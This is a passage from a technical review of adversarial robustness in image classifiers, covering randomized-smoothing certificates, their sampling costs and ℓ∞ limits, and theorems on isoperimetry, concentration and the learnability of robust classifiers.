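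The theorem also accounts for the earlier linear classifier. Noise of up to ε per value fooled it about once in a billion tries, but a crafted change of ε/16 per value was enough to fool it. That change has an ℓ2 length of 3.46ε, which is six times the noise's standard deviation of 0.58ε. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, so the formula applies to it directly, and for a failure rate of one in a billion it gives the same radius of six standard deviations. Near-perfect accuracy under noise therefore protects only against changes with an ℓ2 length of up to a few standard deviations.

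### The guarantee covers the vote

The theorem guarantees nothing about a single run of f, even on the original image. As an extreme case, suppose f mislabels every image whose pixel values are all whole multiples of 1/255, which includes every ordinary digital image, and labels everything else correctly. Adding Gaussian noise almost never produces such an image, so the vote is correct and may have a large certified radius. A system that uses smoothing must therefore return the vote rather than the answer from a single run of f.

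The noise must also be unknown to the attacker. A real system counts a limited number of noisy copies, and an attacker who knew the exact noise in them could design a change against those copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, therefore assume that the defender draws fresh noise for every query.

Attackers beat the randomised defences described earlier by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This is also the right way to attack a smoothed classifier, but it cannot succeed within the certified radius R.

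### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on pA that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

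The second step uses new copies because the most common label in the first round may have led partly by chance. The last step needs no separate estimate of pB, because the other labels together have a share of at most 1 − p.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, then p is 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. With 1,000 copies and the same 99% agreement, the radius would be 0.99.

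The sample size also limits the radius when every copy agrees. If pA were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.999931, the chance of 100,000 agreements in a row would be less than 0.001. The lower bound is therefore 0.999931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81, no image can get a radius above 3.81σ, even if f gives the same label to every input and the true radius is infinite. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

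In published results, this cap causes a sudden drop in certified accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the cap is a radius of 0.95. In an MNIST comparison at that noise level in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), certified accuracy at radius 0.75 ranges from 69% for plain smoothing to 97% for the best method, but at radius 1.00 it is zero for every method.

The error probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certificates, an average of up to ten may give too large a radius. Lowering this probability to one in a million reduces the cap on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

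Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Returning the winning class without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### Base models that can see through noise

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on noisy images. The choice of σ involves a trade-off, because more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. These were their ImageNet results with the best σ for each radius:

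| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Another approach removes the noise before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) applied this to pretrained classifiers, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the image, sets the diffusion model to match this noise level, uses it to denoise the image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem applies without retraining either.

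*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness of their own, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured both approaches on 2,048 ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.5. They used 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph to test the first system, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, and 10,000 to test the second, a diffusion denoiser followed by a large vision transformer.

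| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, ResNet-50 | Certified accuracy, denoiser and transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | 48.2% |

The denoiser helps more as the radius grows. These are not record figures, since a σ chosen for each radius could give higher ones.

Even so, smoothing certifies much higher accuracy than the deterministic methods on large photographs. At a radius of 0.14, the ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues. At radius 1, the 2019 smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues reached 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The 37% figure comes from 500 photographs, so it is uncertain by about four points, much less than the gap. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

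In the same measurements, the system with the denoiser certified 79% of the images at radius 0.25, but only 55% were both certified and correct. About 30% of its certificates therefore guaranteed a wrong label.

Smoothing also works for text, with a different kind of noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its certified accuracy was 84.7% when an attacker could insert one token, 60.3% for three tokens and only 14.5% for five, which is far fewer than prompt injections usually need.

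### Cutting the number of runs

Certifying an input usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the radius is settled. This keeps the original kind of guarantee but saves less time than other methods. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, two methods that stop early still ran the classifier an average of 5,883 and 7,281 times per image, out of a maximum of 10,000.

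That comparison comes from *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), which also trains a second network to predict the vote from the original image in a single run. The method uses held-out images to measure how much the predictions overstate the winner's share, then subtracts a fixed correction from every later prediction. On four datasets, the share of images correctly classified with a positive radius came within 0.84 percentage points of the share under full sampling. The method saves as much computation as the preparation used after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

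In these main results, however, the allowed failure rate for every method is 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001, so up to a quarter of the radii may be too large. Park and colleagues also assume that the images the system receives in use resemble the held-out ones, but an attacker can choose images that don't. The guarantee still applies to the vote, but the system returns the second network's answer, and that network may have adversarial examples of its own.

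Zargarbashi and colleagues do allow for altered images. They replace the certificate with a quick test that approves an image if the base model's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. Using a few hundred unlabelled images and the ordinary certificate, they set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future images are both approved and successfully attacked. The results on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 were:

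| Method | Runs per image | Certified accuracy, radius 0.14 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| Quick test | 51 | 48.5% | 28.0% |

The vote that picks the label uses 50 of the 51 runs. Computing the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image recovers the lost coverage at radius 0.14, but raises the average to 829 runs.

The 5% failure rate is an average over images, and the rate can be higher for some classes. An attacker who can choose which image to alter would target those classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a bounded rate of error is tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets.

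In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network by a linear function near the image, calculate how noise would spread through that function to the scores, and sample from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. They report that this reduces computation nearly tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, without training on noise.

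Lin and colleagues' confidence bound covers the sampling error, but the distribution they sample from is an approximation. They offer a theoretical justification for their certificates. However, a linear approximation is accurate for small changes, and smoothing noise is large. Ordinary sampling can check the certificates directly, because it measures the real vote. If the approximation gives the winning class a clearly higher share than 100,000 real samples do on the same network, the certified radius is too large.

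### Large images and ℓ∞ attacks

The ℓ∞ radius in the opening example shrank from 5.3/255 to 0.8/255 on the larger image, and a better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ cannot fix this. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if only the vote is known, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball of radius R and nothing outside it. In d dimensions, any ℓ∞ ball with a radius above R/√d has corners outside that ℓ2 ball.

Other kinds of noise might seem better suited to ℓ∞. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list formulas for several. For a fair comparison, suppose each kind changes every pixel value with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the winner gets 99% of the vote. The formulas then give these ℓ∞ radii:

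| Noise | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.3/255 | 0.8/255 |
| Density falls exponentially with ℓ∞ size | 0.28/255 | 0.006/255 |
| Uniform | 0.10/255 | 0.002/255 |

The two alternatives do worse, and their radii shrink in proportion to d instead of √d.

A short argument limits the guarantee that any kind of noise can give. Let s be the noise's standard deviation per value, and suppose the attacker adds or subtracts t at each of the d values. Multiply each value's noise by +1 or −1, matching the attacker's signs, and add up the results. For at least one pattern of signs, this sum has a standard deviation of at most s√d, while the attack shifts it by t·d. Now take a base model that answers A whenever the sum is less than 10s√d above its average before the attack. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the model answers A on at least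 99% of noisy copies of the original. If t is 11s/√d, the attack shifts the sum by 11s√d, and A no longer has a majority.

A 99% vote therefore cannot guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above 11s/√d, whatever the noise. With s = 0.5 and a 224 × 224 colour image, this limit is 3.6/255, just under the common budget of 4/255 for large photographs. A certificate could exceed the limit only by using information about the base model beyond its vote.

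More noise raises the limit on the certified radius, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a noisy 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image in which the noise has a quarter of the standard deviation. If the smaller image is still recognisable at σ = 0.5, the larger one should be recognisable at σ = 2. The ℓ2 radius then grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, while the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

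In practice, classifiers need some of the detail that averaging removes. In "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019), raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 44%. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the paper's results, where certified accuracy was already down to 12%.

Hong and colleagues instead vary the noise from pixel to pixel, adding less where the classifier is sensitive and more elsewhere. This stretches the certified region, and the radius of the largest ordinary ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. They report relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii.

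### Is the guarantee good enough for security?

Brau and colleagues, who favour Lipschitz networks, object that smoothing takes a great deal of computation and that its guarantee is only probabilistic.

The second objection is the weaker one if the defender takes the full number of noise samples. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new draw of noise each time, so an error probability of 0.001 per certificate could give up to a 63% chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 attempts. Lowering the error probability to one in a million reduces that maximum to 0.1% and makes the certified radius slightly smaller. The objection is stronger against the shortcuts, because their failure rate is an average over images that the attacker did not choose.

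The computation required depends on what the system has to do. A defender can measure certified accuracy once, on a test set, and afterwards use only the vote, which needs a hundred to a few thousand runs per image and is still protected within the radius. A system that must certify each new image before acting on it needs 100,000 runs each time, which is impractical for a car that has to read a traffic sign. An attacker can also exploit the option to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R can make the vote nearly even, so the system often gives no answer.

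Researchers also disagree about the value of certification in general. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends it as a way out of the cycle of broken defences, and regards robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may create a risk by leading users to expect too much.

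The certified changes are small, which supports their concern. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers changing one value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a small sticker on a traffic sign can easily exceed that radius.

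## Theorems on how much robustness is possible

Better methods may certify robustness to larger changes to a photograph, unless there is a limit that no method can pass. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four explanations for why classifiers remain easy to fool: a robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right method yet. Theorems support each of the first three explanations, but whether these theorems apply to photographs depends on their definition of an adversarial example and their assumptions about the data.

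### Isoperimetry

Of all flat shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. This is an isoperimetric inequality, and similar inequalities hold for spheres, cubes and probability distributions. They give a minimum for how much a set grows when one adds every point within a given distance of it.

To apply this to a classifier, let E be the set of inputs it gets wrong. Under the error-region definition, an attacker with budget r succeeds on every input within distance r of E, so the adversarial risk is the probability of the enlarged set. The inequality gives a lower bound on that risk, which depends on the probability of E but not on E's shape or on how the classifier works.

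Diochnos and colleagues use this argument for inputs of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sets that grow most slowly are those containing every input within a certain number of bit flips of some centre. Suppose n is 10,000 and the centre is all zeros. The number of 1s in a random input averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If a classifier errs on the 1% of inputs with the fewest 1s, it errs on those with fewer than about 4,884. Half of all inputs have at most 5,000, so an attacker can cause an error on any of them by flipping at most about 116 bits. For any other error set of the same probability, that many flips would still be enough on at least half of all inputs.

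For large n, the number of flips that raises the error from μ to μ′ is at most about

√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

where Φ⁻¹ is the function from the smoothing formula. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips after rounding up, which is 117 bits, or 1.2% of the input, when n is 10,000. Going from 1% to 99% takes 234. The bound that Diochnos and colleagues prove for every n is looser, at 152 bits for an error of 50%.

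With a million bits, the same attack changes only 0.12% of the input. Better accuracy helps slowly, since a classifier would have to cut its ordinary error from 1% to under two in a million to double the 117 flips. A classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples under this definition, so the theorem does not rule out perfect robustness.

Diochnos and colleagues assume that the bits are independent. Real images do not meet this assumption because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they acknowledge that their result does not cover images.

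### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset simple enough to compare trained networks with a theorem. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier must say which sphere the point is on. They prove that if the classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average ℓ2 distance to its nearest error is at most about

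Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. The theorem uses the error-region definition. The attacker moves along the sphere, so the true label never changes.

A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a PGD attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum, so on this dataset the networks are about as robust as their error rates allow.

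But a perfect classifier exists, because a point's distance from the centre determines its class. One of the three designs, a network that squares its internal values, learned the task perfectly from 50 million examples. Trained on one million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gets a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The method identifies a point's sphere from its distances to other points, since two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart.

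Gilmer and colleagues then checked whether a similar theorem could explain the weakness of MNIST networks. They constructed a set containing 1% of the digits that lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Any bound based only on the error rate would also have to hold for the constructed set, so it could not explain why the network's errors are five times closer. Unlike points on the sphere, MNIST images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others.

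### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption closer to real images. They suppose that a generator turns a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image, and that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t. If no label covers more than half of the images, then the share of images on which a change of size η alters the classifier's answer is at least

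1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L is 1, that is a change of 2. If images also have about the same ℓ2 length as z, this change is 20% of an image's length when d is 100 but only 2% when d is 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so the theorem holds even for a classifier that is always right, because the altered image may really belong to another class. They also prove that classifiers are vulnerable to some of the same changes. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images and neither gives any label to more than 45% of them, at least 73% of images have a single change of size 2L that alters both classifiers' answers.

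To test the bound, they trained generators with d = 100 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, estimated the generators' smoothness, and attacked networks on the generated images. The table shows the size of change that is enough for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of a typical image's length:

| Network | Limit from the theorem | Measured, altered image must come from the generator | Measured, any change allowed |
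|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The adversarially trained network is ten times as robust to unrestricted changes as the ordinary one, and the theorem's upper limit on robustness is fifty times higher than that. The limit therefore does not explain why these networks are so easy to fool. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit is probably too high, because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

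### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They use the corrupted-instance definition and assume that each class has a bounded probability density over the cube of all possible images, with values from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class relative to the uniform distribution. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, the share of the class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

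1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

At ε = 0.5, the formula gives 93% for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. Once U exceeds about 15, the result is negative, so it imposes no constraint.

Real classes are far denser than that. If the images in a CIFAR-10 class filled a box in which each of the 3,072 values covered 80% of its range, U would be about 10²⁹⁸. The bound would then be vacuous even at ε = 10, where it is informative only if U is below about 10²⁷⁵. Photographs of cats fill a much smaller part of the cube than this box does, so their U is higher still.

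The formula is the same for ℓ∞ attacks, and at 8/255 its value is negative even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues describe their ℓ∞ result as weak, although a tighter version can be informative when there are many classes. They conclude that vulnerability depends mainly on how the data are distributed, not on the number of dimensions.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary errors from limits that apply to every classifier. Pydi and Jog, among others, have derived limits of the second kind. An attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image if they are at most 2ε apart. If 10% of the images in each of two equally common classes can be paired this way, any classifier is wrong about at least one image in each pair, so the corrupted-instance risk is at least 5%. Yang and colleagues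 found practically no such pairs in photographs at the usual budgets, so this limit is close to zero for their samples.

### Measuring concentration in photographs

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the error-region argument from particular distributions to any concentrated one. A distribution is concentrated if every set with, say, 1% of the probability is close to 99% of all points. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, gives a general formula. If the error set has probability μ, an attacker with a large enough budget ε reaches it from at least this share of inputs:

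1 − exp( −(ε − √(2c · ln(1/μ)))² / (2c) )

The constant c depends on the distribution and is 1 for independent standard normal values. With c = 1 and μ = 1%, a budget of 6.1 is enough to reach 99% of inputs in any number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 100, so this budget is about 6% of its length. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for some distributions an efficient attacker can find these adversarial examples, provided the ordinary error rate is not negligible.

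Whether photographs are concentrated is an empirical question. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate the answer from a sample of images. They search for a set of a given probability that grows as little as possible. If they find one that hardly grows, a classifier that erred only on that set would be robust, so concentration cannot be what makes real networks fragile.

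They used this method on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and found an error set that grew to 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among sets with a flat boundary and found one of the required probability that grew to only 6.3%. Concentration therefore allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, while the RobustBench record, which uses the corrupted-instance definition, is 73.71%. Apart from sampling error, a better search could only raise the 93.7% figure. The paper cautions that a classifier with exactly these errors may be impossible to learn.

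*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers. It argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels, which are not part of concentration.

The concentration may be weak partly because photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that such data have a different weakness, because many directions lead off the surface and a classifier can be right everywhere on it but wrong just beside it. They prove that training on balls around the data uses samples inefficiently, but that both this method and nearest-neighbour classification become robust if the samples cover the surface densely enough.

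Recent theory has not tightened the general limits for photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to convolutional networks with random weights, which differ greatly from trained ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and expresses doubt that it alone explains practical adversarial examples.

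### Learning from examples

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. Gourdeau and colleagues study this problem in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, in which a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, return a classifier with low error. The number of examples may grow at most polynomially with n, the number of input bits, and with the required accuracy and confidence. For robust learning, the error is the error-region risk.

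They prove that no non-trivial class of functions is robustly learnable in this sense for every distribution, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it has at most two functions and they disagree on every input.

The proof is easiest to see with dictators, which are functions that copy one bit of the input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose that these two bits are always equal in the data, so every example fits both functions. The attacker changes an input that begins 11 to begin 01. The right answer is now 0 if the true function is c₁ and 1 if it is c₂, so any classifier is wrong in one of the two cases. The same is true near every input, so the classifier's risks against c₁ and c₂ add up to at least 1. If a coin toss decides which function is true, the expected risk is at least 1/2, however many examples the learner has. Ordinary learning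 is easy here, because either function has zero error on unaltered data.

To prove the general theorem, Gourdeau and colleagues use distributions in which the inputs that would settle the question occur too rarely to appear in a sample of reasonable size. The theorem requires a single method to work for all distributions, including those designed to defeat it. Photographs come from a particular distribution, so the theorem does not show that robust image classification is infeasible. But the ambiguity can occur in real data, as it does in MNIST between the number of bright pixels and the shape of the digit.

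Monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only if every bit on a list is 1, can be hard to learn robustly even when the inputs are uniformly random. Suppose the true list is one of two lists with 40 bits each and none in common. An input gets label 1 about once in a trillion draws, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0, and the learner cannot tell from them which list is right. On at least half of all inputs, an attacker who can flip 20 bits can turn every bit on the second list to 1 while the first list still contains a 0. The two candidates disagree on the altered input, so any classifier the learner returns has an expected risk of about 1/4 or more.

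This argument works whenever the attacker's budget grows faster than log n. If it grows no faster than log n, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable, both for uniform bits and for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. The learner can identify a short list of bits from the examples, and the attacker can rarely complete a list much longer than the budget. These results describe growth rates, so they give no exact threshold for a particular n.

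The attacker here needs far fewer flips than the √n in the theorem of Diochnos and colleagues. Their theorem applies to every classifier with some error, no matter how its designer found it, while this one relies on what the examples leave undetermined.

### More data and a wider choice of classifiers

In other cases, robust learning is possible but needs more data than ordinary learning. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* describes a task, due to Schmidt and colleagues, that an ordinary learner can solve from a single example. Learning to be robust to ℓ∞ changes of constant size on this task takes at least on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of features. This result uses the corrupted-instance definition.

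A small calculation shows why robustness can require more training examples. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, plus normal noise with standard deviation 5. A learner that uses one example as its weights is right about 99.99% of the time, because the noise averages out over so many features. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 can exploit all of them and bring accuracy close to zero. Averaging 25 examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the weights to 1, which raises accuracy under the same attack to almost 100%. In the general construction, the noise grows with the number of features, so the number of examples must grow too.

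The gains from extra training images on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the idea that robust learning needs more data, although real images do not follow two normal distributions. Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the number of extra examples needed in the task with two normal distributions is limited. The task allows 2ᵈ possible distributions, and their method finds a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to d, if computing time is unlimited.

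Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that robust learning can also depend on whether the learner may return a classifier from outside the class it is compared with. They used the corrupted-instance definition and studied classes with finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For any such class and any distribution, a learner that may return an outside classifier can come close to the robustness of the best member of the class, but some of these classes are impossible to learn robustly if the learner must return a member.

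This does not contradict the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues, because the definition and the goal are different. In the dictator example, flipping one bit changes the answer of either dictator on every input, so both have risk 1 under the corrupted-instance definition. Any hypothesis does at least as well as the better of them.

### When computation is the obstacle

Before the cryptographic tasks mentioned earlier, Bubeck and colleagues had constructed similar tasks in which a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find it. Algorithms in this model learn about the data only through estimated averages.

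Gourdeau and colleagues give a simpler proof, which assumes only that some ordinary learning problem is hard. They take such a problem, repeat every input bit 2k + 1 times, and add the correct label as one last bit. With k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. An ordinary learner can predict the label perfectly from the last bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change the last bit but not the majority in any block, so the true label stays the same and a robust classifier must compute it from the blocks. An efficient robust learner would therefore solve the original problem, which is hard by assumption. The proof works for both the error-region and the corrupted-instance definition.

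Photographs do not include their labels, but Tsipras and colleagues suggest that they may contain features that predict the label well and that an attacker can easily change. Nobody has shown that learning without such features is hard in the sense of these proofs.

### People as a counterexample

People recognise most photographs despite small changes to the pixels. A theorem about every classifier also covers human vision, so if it implies that tiny changes would fool people too, its assumptions are probably wrong for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues make this point about their own result, writing that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a very large number of inputs can describe natural images. With 100 inputs (d = 100), their limits are loose enough not to conflict with robust human vision. The same objection applies to Shafahi and colleagues' assumption that classes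 are spread thinly over the cube.

This argument is weaker against the error-region theorems, which derive their limit from a classifier's errors. If human judgement defines the true label, people make no errors by definition, so the limit does not apply to them.

Human vision suggests that a fairly robust classifier exists, but not that a program can find one from a fixed set of labelled photographs. People can also ask about things they have not seen before. In the dictator example, a learner that could ask for the label of one input beginning 01 would know which function was correct. Gourdeau and colleagues recommend studying robust learning with such queries, because without them, requiring the right answer throughout a ball may be too strict.
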